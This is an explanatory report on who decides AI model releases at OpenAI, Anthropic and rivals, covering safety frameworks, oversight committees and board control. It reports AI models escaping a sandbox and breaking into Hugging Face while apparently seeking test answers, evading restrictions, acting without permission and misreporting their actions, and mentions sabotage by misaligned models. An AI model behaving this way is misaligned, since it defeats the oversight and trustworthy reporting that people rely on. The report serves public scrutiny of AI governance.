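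That argument is weaker when the fault is in one company's product. The ChatGPT update that flattered users in 2025 did harm that a review at OpenAI could have prevented, whatever its competitors were doing. When all the leading models share a danger, competition is a reason to require review for everyone rather than to abandon it. The FDA does this for medicines, since a foreign company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must satisfy the same regulator as a domestic one. Controlling sales would be much less effective against a developer that gives its model away, because anyone could download a copy from abroad.

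## Who inside an AI company decides whether to release a model?

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether to release a model, and senior executives make that decision at most of its leading rivals. Safety staff test the model and recommend what to do, but they seldom have a veto. Companies usually set out the procedure in a safety framework, their published rules for testing their most capable models and deciding what safeguards they need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine included conditions for holding back a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. xAI's framework had conditions for holding back a release but not for halting development.

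### A release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers from AI models: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, helping them carry out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each danger has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

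The decision has five steps.

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because refusals would hide what it can do. They put the results in a capabilities report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests, including by outsiders.
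3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a safeguards report on how it could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk.

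The group has good information but little independence or authority. It cannot block a release or delay one by withholding its advice, because OpenAI's leadership may decide without it, and the framework expressly rules out a "filibuster". OpenAI's chief executive can also overrule the group, whereas a university president can't overrule an IRB's refusal. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say on what the group recommends.

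At OpenAI, nobody below the board can stop a launch by appealing the decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material, and can report a suspected breach of the framework. OpenAI promises to investigate these reports, but not to hold the release until the investigation ends. The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

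In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply these rules to Astra, the first model it rated Critical. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the company's restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI had not done so. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest training run until August 28, while smaller-scale work continued. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It did not name the person who had judged them sufficient.

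Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards when it already needed them. The objection seems fair, although the delay was real and probably expensive. Within the same few weeks, OpenAI wrote the standard for Astra and decided that Astra met it. That is when a company has the strongest reason to choose a standard its model can meet.

### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate set of rules, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union.

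| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control |
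| A model at the highest level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No automatic halt |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Significant new agents are covered | Covered in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight |

Not For Private Gain calls the second framework a watered-down version of the first and worries that OpenAI will take the second more seriously, because violating it can lead to penalties in California. When OpenAI (2026) published the second framework, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The critics are right that the second framework drops the automatic halt, but it also covers much smaller disasters and more kinds of danger. They also complain that OpenAI now says only that it "may" consult outside experts, but its earlier promise of outside testing already applied only when OpenAI thought a release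 warranted it and suitable testers were available. The second framework refers readers to the first for details of who decides, so the decision-maker hasn't changed.

The last row of the table covers internal deployment, which means using a model inside the company that made it, before or without a public release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A procedure that began only when somebody proposed a release would have come too late to prevent this.

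OpenAI has since added earlier checks. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so its involvement seems optional.

Staff also have some power to stop a model during training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a slower response on September 20, when a model in training got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring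 system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours.

### Who decides at other companies

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published or updated frameworks in 2025. These frameworks vary in how clearly they identify a decision-maker.

| Company | Who prepares the case | Who decides | Is one person responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | Yes, the chief executive |
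| Anthropic (rules until February 2026) | Staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Two people share the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Staff | A corporate body, such as its AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council | No |
| Meta | A team from several disciplines | Company leaders | No |
| Microsoft | Staff, who attach a recommendation | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | By role, but delegation is allowed |
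| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | It intended to assign a "risk owner" to each main danger |

A council can bring more expertise to a decision than one executive, but it is harder to hold anyone responsible if the decision is bad. xAI's plan had the opposite weakness, because its risk owners would have been held responsible for a badly managed danger but had no clear power to stop a release.

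Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to an internal safety officer with a veto. The officer's duties included approving decisions to train or release models, but the policy did not specify what would happen if the chief executive disagreed. Since 2024 the officer has been Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. A chief executive would find it hard to ignore him, but he also helps lead the research that produces the models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its current governance commitments as similar to the previous ones. Employees can report suspected breaches, and Anthropic (2026) has added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

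Companies also differ on internal deployment. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its reviews to some large-scale internal uses. Anthropic argues that the danger of sabotage by a misaligned model is currently greatest inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successors' training or with evidence about their safety.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic made an unusually strong commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

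Anthropic's main argument is that the public's safety depends on every leading developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The company conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

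The test results were also no longer clear, and a promise to pause at a threshold is less useful if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and risk reports that explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Outside experts are to review some of these reports, and a trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors must approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also promised to follow stricter rules if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It can still pause whenever it considers that appropriate.

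In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic was giving up firm barriers and would now rely on arguments that it found reasonable. He credited the company for admitting this instead of quietly breaking its word before a launch.

The strength of Anthropic's argument depends on how its rivals would respond to a pause. If they would take its customers and continue, Anthropic could lose its influence during a long pause while protecting few people. It might lose much less during a short one. OpenAI paused for two weeks in 2026 and still prepared Astra for release within weeks.

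The old promise was also useful inside Anthropic, regardless of what competitors did. It gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a simple reason to refuse a release: the safeguards were not ready. Under the new policy, an officer who wants to stop a release has to argue that its dangers outweigh its benefits, including the benefit of keeping up with less careful companies. That argument is much harder to win against a chief executive who has a launch date to meet. However, the promise was never a reliable restraint, because Anthropic could withdraw it.

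OpenAI had allowed itself a narrower exception since 2025. It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than simply citing competition, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

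### The Deployment Safety Board

A review procedure works only if no one can launch a model without going through it. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to *The New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's technology, then confirmed that they had.

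In 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company about the release of a model that the board had not approved. According to Piedmont Exedra, she also told the jury that OpenAI had become more focused on products during her time there, and that in late 2024 she learned it was dissolving her team. She left because she saw no other role there in which she could do the work she wanted.

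Musk's lawyer also alleged that chief executive Sam Altman had released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The lawyer asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, to assume this was true. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is good advice for boards, but it is not evidence for the allegation.

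The Indian test shows that a joint board's approval could be formally required and still be easy to skip. A university needs its IRB's approval before it can receive federal money for a study, whereas Microsoft already had the model and could give users access to it without the board's approval. A company could make its own procedure harder to evade by configuring its systems to block any model launch without an electronic sign-off from the safety reviewers.

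### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk in a way meant to catch this kind of evasion. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) proposed that AI companies do the same. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and manage its risks. The second line is specialists who help the first line but also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both. The first two lines answer to management, while internal audit reports to the board.

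GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026, shows how the lines could work. The first line would be the researchers and product managers who built it. They had to balance the risk that the model would be lazy and keep asking permission against the risk that it would be persistent and do things nobody authorized. According to Mint, internal tests found that the model sometimes continued without asking, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and misreported what it had done.

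The second line would be the Safety Advisory Group and any safety staff who challenged the launch on the basis of those results. OpenAI withheld the model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explaining that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Bad test results led to a decision not to release, which is a good sign for the second line. But OpenAI did not say who made the decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether safety staff persuaded an executive who was reluctant to withhold the model or nobody had wanted to release it.

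Afterwards, internal audit would check whether staff had run the planned tests, whether anyone had left out awkward results and whether the full recommendation had reached the person who decided. Anthropic published the results of a similar check in October 2024. It found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It considered the risk minimal. The lapses were small, but outsiders could hardly have discovered them without the company's help.

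The three lines model has well-known weaknesses. The first line often earns more by taking risks than by reducing them. The second line may lack the skill to challenge the first, or see only what the first line chooses to show it. Each line may also relax because it expects another to catch problems. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk, even though most large companies surveyed used them. He thought their effect probably depends on how a company implements them.

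### Do powerful risk officers make a difference?

The best outside evidence comes from banks and concerns the second line. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored the risk management of more than 70 large American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), partly to measure whether risk officers had real power. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among its five best-paid, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. The score also took account of whether the board's risk committee met often and included independent directors with banking experience.

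Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk in the next.

The banks chose their own risk officers, so caution may explain both why a bank hired a powerful one and why it made safer loans. The study also measured losses to banks and their shareholders, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who have no connection with the company. That gives the company's executives less reason than a bank's to listen to a risk officer.

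Even so, the study suggests an easy way to judge a safety role, by the rank and pay of the person who holds it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would probably score poorly as an institution, because its members serve one-year terms and its chair is expected to rotate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would score well on rank. But Kaplan's other job is much like helping to run a bank's trading desk, which a bank would not normally let its chief risk officer do.

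## Can OpenAI's safety committee stop a release?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors, can legally halt the release of a model even if the chief executive wants to go ahead. Its chair has testified that it formally asked for delays twice. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a refusal would survive a serious dispute with management. In 2023 OpenAI's directors used a much larger legal power when they fired the chief executive, and he was reinstated within a week.

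On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with them. They had the authority to do so because the nonprofit controlled the company. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote. But within three days Microsoft offered to hire Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him there. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares that the dismissal put in doubt. Altman returned on November 22, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

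This was an imperfect test of safety oversight. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that they had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of product safety. The directors also told employees almost nothing about their reasons, which made it hard for anyone to support them. Even so, the episode showed that, in practice, a board can't enforce a decision if the employees and investors the company needs are determined to reverse it.

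### What the committee may do

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its first four members, according to OpenAI (2024). He left that September, when the board gave the committee authority to oversee safety in model development and release. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

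These powers rested on a board resolution, which the board could have repealed. They became harder to withdraw in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object to the change if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains five paragraphs that directly concern the committee. In the table, "the company" means the public benefit corporation.

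| Paragraph | What OpenAI agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors and the committee consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits | Which decisions count as safety and security |
| 9 | The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has, by contract, an approval right over the company's safety and security actions | The wording of the contract, which OpenAI has not published |
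| 10 | The chair does not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get | Whether those directors hear about problems in time |
| 11 | The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it | What happens if the nonprofit's board later weakens this authority |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director will serve only on the nonprofit's board | Whether that director will join the committee |

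On paper, the committee can veto a release, because the company's management cannot override its decision. It can also consider more than an IRB can, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, benefits all of humanity. The committee can therefore consider people who never use the model and effects that are years away. Under the Common Rule, IRBs are supposed to leave both aside.

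Despite the ban on considering profits, a director who favours a release can argue that humanity will benefit from a useful model, or from OpenAI staying ahead of less careful rivals. Paragraph 8 does not rule out this argument, and Anthropic made a similar one when it gave up its promise to pause.

Someone can enforce these conditions on the public's behalf, an arrangement that ordinary public benefit corporations lack. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists matching commitments and explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". Disputes over the California memorandum go to a court in San Francisco.

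Paragraph 11 requires the nonprofit to give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not expressly require his consent. This is a significant gap, although he could presumably object or go to court. By contrast, a university cannot exempt itself from the Common Rule by notifying the government, at least for government-funded research.

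### Where the power would apply

The committee can intervene in a release after the Safety Advisory Group has made its recommendation and the chief executive has decided, as it could with Astra, the model that OpenAI rated Critical in 2026. It can approve the release, ask for more evidence, require another safeguard or halt the release.

If the committee doubted that OpenAI could tell what Astra was doing, it could refuse to approve the model until OpenAI restored the monitoring, even if it considered Astra's defences against hackers adequate. Altman could not overrule the refusal. Not For Private Gain cited a report that a new technique had made Astra smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. OpenAI's thresholds measure whether a model can do certain dangerous things, so a model with adequate safeguards against those dangers could still be difficult to monitor.

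The committee has less influence over the many decisions that come before a release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a significant number of Astra and other cyber-related projects were still paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. Four or five directors who meet occasionally can set that standard, but they can hardly decide day to day which projects must stop and when each can restart.

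OpenAI has not made clear who makes the larger decisions of this kind. It wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that in September "we paused training and evaluation of our most capable models" and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The committee might have ordered that pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

It is unclear whether a refusal would hold if management and investors fought it. Delaying one model is much less drastic than dismissing the chief executive, as the board did in 2023, and it need not threaten anybody's job. Employees may also be more sympathetic than they were then. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter addressed partly to the committee by three dismissed safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. But OpenAI plans to sell shares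 to the public in 2027 or sooner. A long halt to its best model just before the sale would cost employees and investors a great deal of money, and the committee could then face the same kind of pressure the board faced in 2023.

### Two formal delays

In November 2025, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that on many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He added that nobody had pushed back.

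His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases. Not For Private Gain, which is otherwise critical of OpenAI, relied on that testimony to rate the company compliant with paragraph 11. The requests for data are also encouraging, because two of the review boards in the GAO's undercover test obstructed the fake study by asking for documents. Unlike the Safety Advisory Group, the committee can evidently delay a model just by asking a question.

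Outsiders do not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. An IRB that refuses a study must at least give the researcher its reasons in writing. Management may not have resisted the delays because it accepts the committee's authority, or because the committee asked only for delays that management could easily accept. Kolter's testimony contains no example of a refusal that Altman contested, so the committee's veto has not yet been tested publicly.

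Secrecy could weaken the committee in a dispute. The directors who dismissed Altman lost support partly because they didn't explain their decision. If the committee halted an important release, it would probably need to publish its reasons quickly, at least in outline. That would be easier if it already routinely published its reasons in minor cases.

### The Hugging Face incident

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were taking a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the agents were apparently looking for the answers.

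The committee's power to halt a release was of no use here because, according to OpenAI (2026), the most capable model involved was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. But the committee also oversees safety practices in model development, and paragraph 11 allows it to require "mitigation measures", the most severe of which is halting a release. It could therefore probably have required OpenAI to monitor these tests more closely or suspend them, if it had known that something was wrong.

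In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet when they should have been isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant. They had the affected system repaired, and testing resumed within days. Not For Private Gain adds that on June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI was not running its software for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests.

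Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI says its own security alert came on July 19 and its staff connected the two events the next day. Since the managers in charge didn't know what their models were doing, the committee may well have had no chance to find out. That reasonably excuses its members, but it does little to justify an arrangement in which the committee can correct the company's mistakes only after the company recognizes them.

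OpenAI has described the committee's role after the incident but not before it. The committee oversaw the company's investigation and received regular briefings on new controls and how they affected research. OpenAI also planned to review the findings with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. It has not disclosed whether the committee:

- had agreed to tests with reduced safeguards;
- heard about the warning signs in May and June;
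- had any say in restarting the tests in July;
- demanded any of the changes that followed, or only heard about them.

These omissions matter because a briefing can leave every decision with management. The 1969 committee that considered the Tuskegee study also received a briefing.

The incident led California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the memorandum, to sue both the nonprofit and the company on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and admitted to having lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed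 cyberattacks. OpenAI may have discovered many of these incidents only when it looked back. But if it knew about even a few of them at the time, the committee should have asked about the testing environment before July.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breach of the memorandum. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

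The complaint also casts doubt on how much the memorandum helps the attorney general supervise OpenAI. Senior people at the company are supposed to be available to meet his office every quarter, yet Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt with his office constructively. If Bonta is right, the meetings have not given him enough information to judge whether the committee is working.

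### Part-time directors and overlapping boards

The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit still had no chief executive. It had made its first full-time hires in March, and the ones it announced were for grants and general operations.

If the committee lacks staff, the nonprofit's board could get them from the company. Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to supply, free of charge, the staff and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. But the board may not see the need. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering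 a question about research staff, so he was not disowning the committee, but his answer gave the nonprofit little role as an overseer.

Staff borrowed from the company would understand its models but depend on it for their pay and promotion. The nonprofit would do better to employ a few technical people who report to the committee and can look at test results themselves. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. He later signed Not For Private Gain's critical report.

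Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company it is supposed to control, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring. *Not For Private Gain* counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One is Adam D'Angelo, a founding member of the safety committee, who runs Quora, a large OpenAI customer. An IRB member with a conflicting interest in a study cannot vote on it.

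OpenAI has some protections against such conflicts. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their duties, and most of the company's directors must be independent, although the company's board decides who qualifies. LAist reported in 2025 that OpenAI did not answer a request for details about how it would keep the nonprofit independent. Nonprofit directors who attend the company's board meetings should know more about its plans than outsiders would. But when the nonprofit's board considers whether the company took too great a risk, most of the directors judging that decision will have taken part in it.

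The directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board are in a stronger position. Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that the nonprofit has the sole right to appoint the company's directors but shares the right to remove them. The nonprofit has no shareholders, so investors cannot vote Kolter off its board.

OpenAI also has not publicly defined the "safety and security" decisions that need the committee's approval. Kolter told O'Brien that the phrase includes the effects of chatbots on people's mental health as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A narrow definition might leave out tests of models that OpenAI doesn't plan to release, and the worst known failure occurred in such a test. But a broad definition would give a few part-time directors more decisions than they could examine properly.

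### Paul Christiano's appointment

OpenAI answered part of this criticism on September 9, 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the board and safety committee of its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano is a well-known AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government. The foundation announced that he would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment met the requirement in paragraph 14 seven weeks before the deadline.

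Christiano is an unlikely choice for a company that wants a compliant overseer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He described his decision to join as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj) reported that Christiano also wanted developers to slow down when necessary.

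What Christiano can do matters more than why OpenAI appointed him. He has the expertise to notice when a safety case is weak, and he has no seat on the company's board to divide his loyalties. If he resigned in protest, the news would attract a lot of attention, as the resignations from Axon's ethics board did. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls his appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident, which may be true.

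Still, Christiano has only one vote. The committee had four members in late 2025, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If they have all stayed, directors who sit on both boards still outnumber Kolter and Christiano three to two. Christiano has made the committee more independent and better able to judge technical evidence, but its authority has not changed, and he has no more time than any other part-time director.

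### The missing annual report

In paragraph 17 of the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward its mission. The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025, so the first report was due by about the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain found that none had appeared by September, and there is no sign of one since. The memorandum sets no exact date, so OpenAI has some room to argue that the report is not late.

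Even if the report had been on time, it might not have covered the committee, because paragraph 17 calls only for a description of progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain recommends that OpenAI include how the committee used its powers, what staff and money it had, how it learned of safety incidents, and the terms of the contract behind its approval right. OpenAI could provide most of this without revealing anything useful to a competitor or a hacker. For example, it could report how many releases the committee reviewed and delayed each year, and what safeguards the committee required.

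Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The public evidence of how the committee used its powers in its first two years consists mainly of a few answers Kolter gave under oath in a lawsuit that OpenAI did not bring.

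## Who controls the boards of Anthropic and its rivals?

Five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic can elect and remove a majority of its directors. The trustees cannot block a model's release themselves, and the company's founders can apparently overrule them with enough support from employees. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no comparable body. Their founders hold shares with extra votes, so they can remove a director who opposes a release.

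### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

When Anthropic introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it argued that becoming a public benefit corporation was not enough, because directors would still answer only to shareholders. It therefore made the trust a shareholder that does not profit from the company's success. The trust holds a single Class T share, used mainly to elect and remove certain directors.

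At first the trust chose one of Anthropic's five directors. It gained a majority in April 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to an announcement quoted by Kingston, a professor of business ethics. That majority may be less secure than it sounds. thezvi, who went through Anthropic's share prospectus in October, describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the others.

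Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and trustees now choose their own successors. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers. Management therefore cannot dismiss a troublesome trustee, but the other trustees can decline to reappoint one at the end of a one-year term.

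Three of the five current trustees joined in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, in January. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July (Asianet Newsable, *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*), and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October (CNA, *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*). The other two are Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health.

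The trustees are distinguished, but none of them made a career in AI safety. Cuéllar comes closest. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* notes that he helped lead a California working group on advanced AI models. One of the original trustees was Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If so, the trustees will need someone else to tell them whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and the people who know most about those safeguards work for Anthropic.

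### The founders' share

Anthropic became a public company in November 2026 with five classes of shares. NDTV Profit explains what each one does.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | General matters, with one vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A limited set of matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
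| N | Mainly business partners | Generally nothing |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic sells. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can usually decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Two of the founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president, run the company. Another, Jared Kaplan, is the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties have included approving releases. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the Class A shareholders' votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

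The founders therefore elect the minority of directors that the trust does not, and public investors cannot decide who is elected to either group. This protects Anthropic from investors who want faster launches, but not from founders who want them. The founders also have a financial interest that the trustees lack, since each holds more than 240 million Class A shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces that interest but does not remove it.

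The founders' control could last for decades. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The trust would keep its majority, and Class A shareholders would elect the other directors.

### Who can overrule the trust?

The founders cannot use their 50.1% to remove the trust's directors. They would have to change the trust's powers, which Anthropic's rules have always allowed. Morley and colleagues describe three ways of doing so under the 2023 terms:

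- the trustees and the shareholders agree to a change;
- the trustees and the directors agree to one, but only before the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board;
- a supermajority of shareholders makes the change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the third a "failsafe" and justified it by saying that the trust was an experiment. The required supermajority was to grow as the trust gained power. Neither Anthropic's statement nor its lawyers' account includes the percentages.

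Before the share sale, the power to overrule Anthropic's trust belonged largely to investors. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. The new share classes seem to have shifted power toward people inside the company. Thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust.

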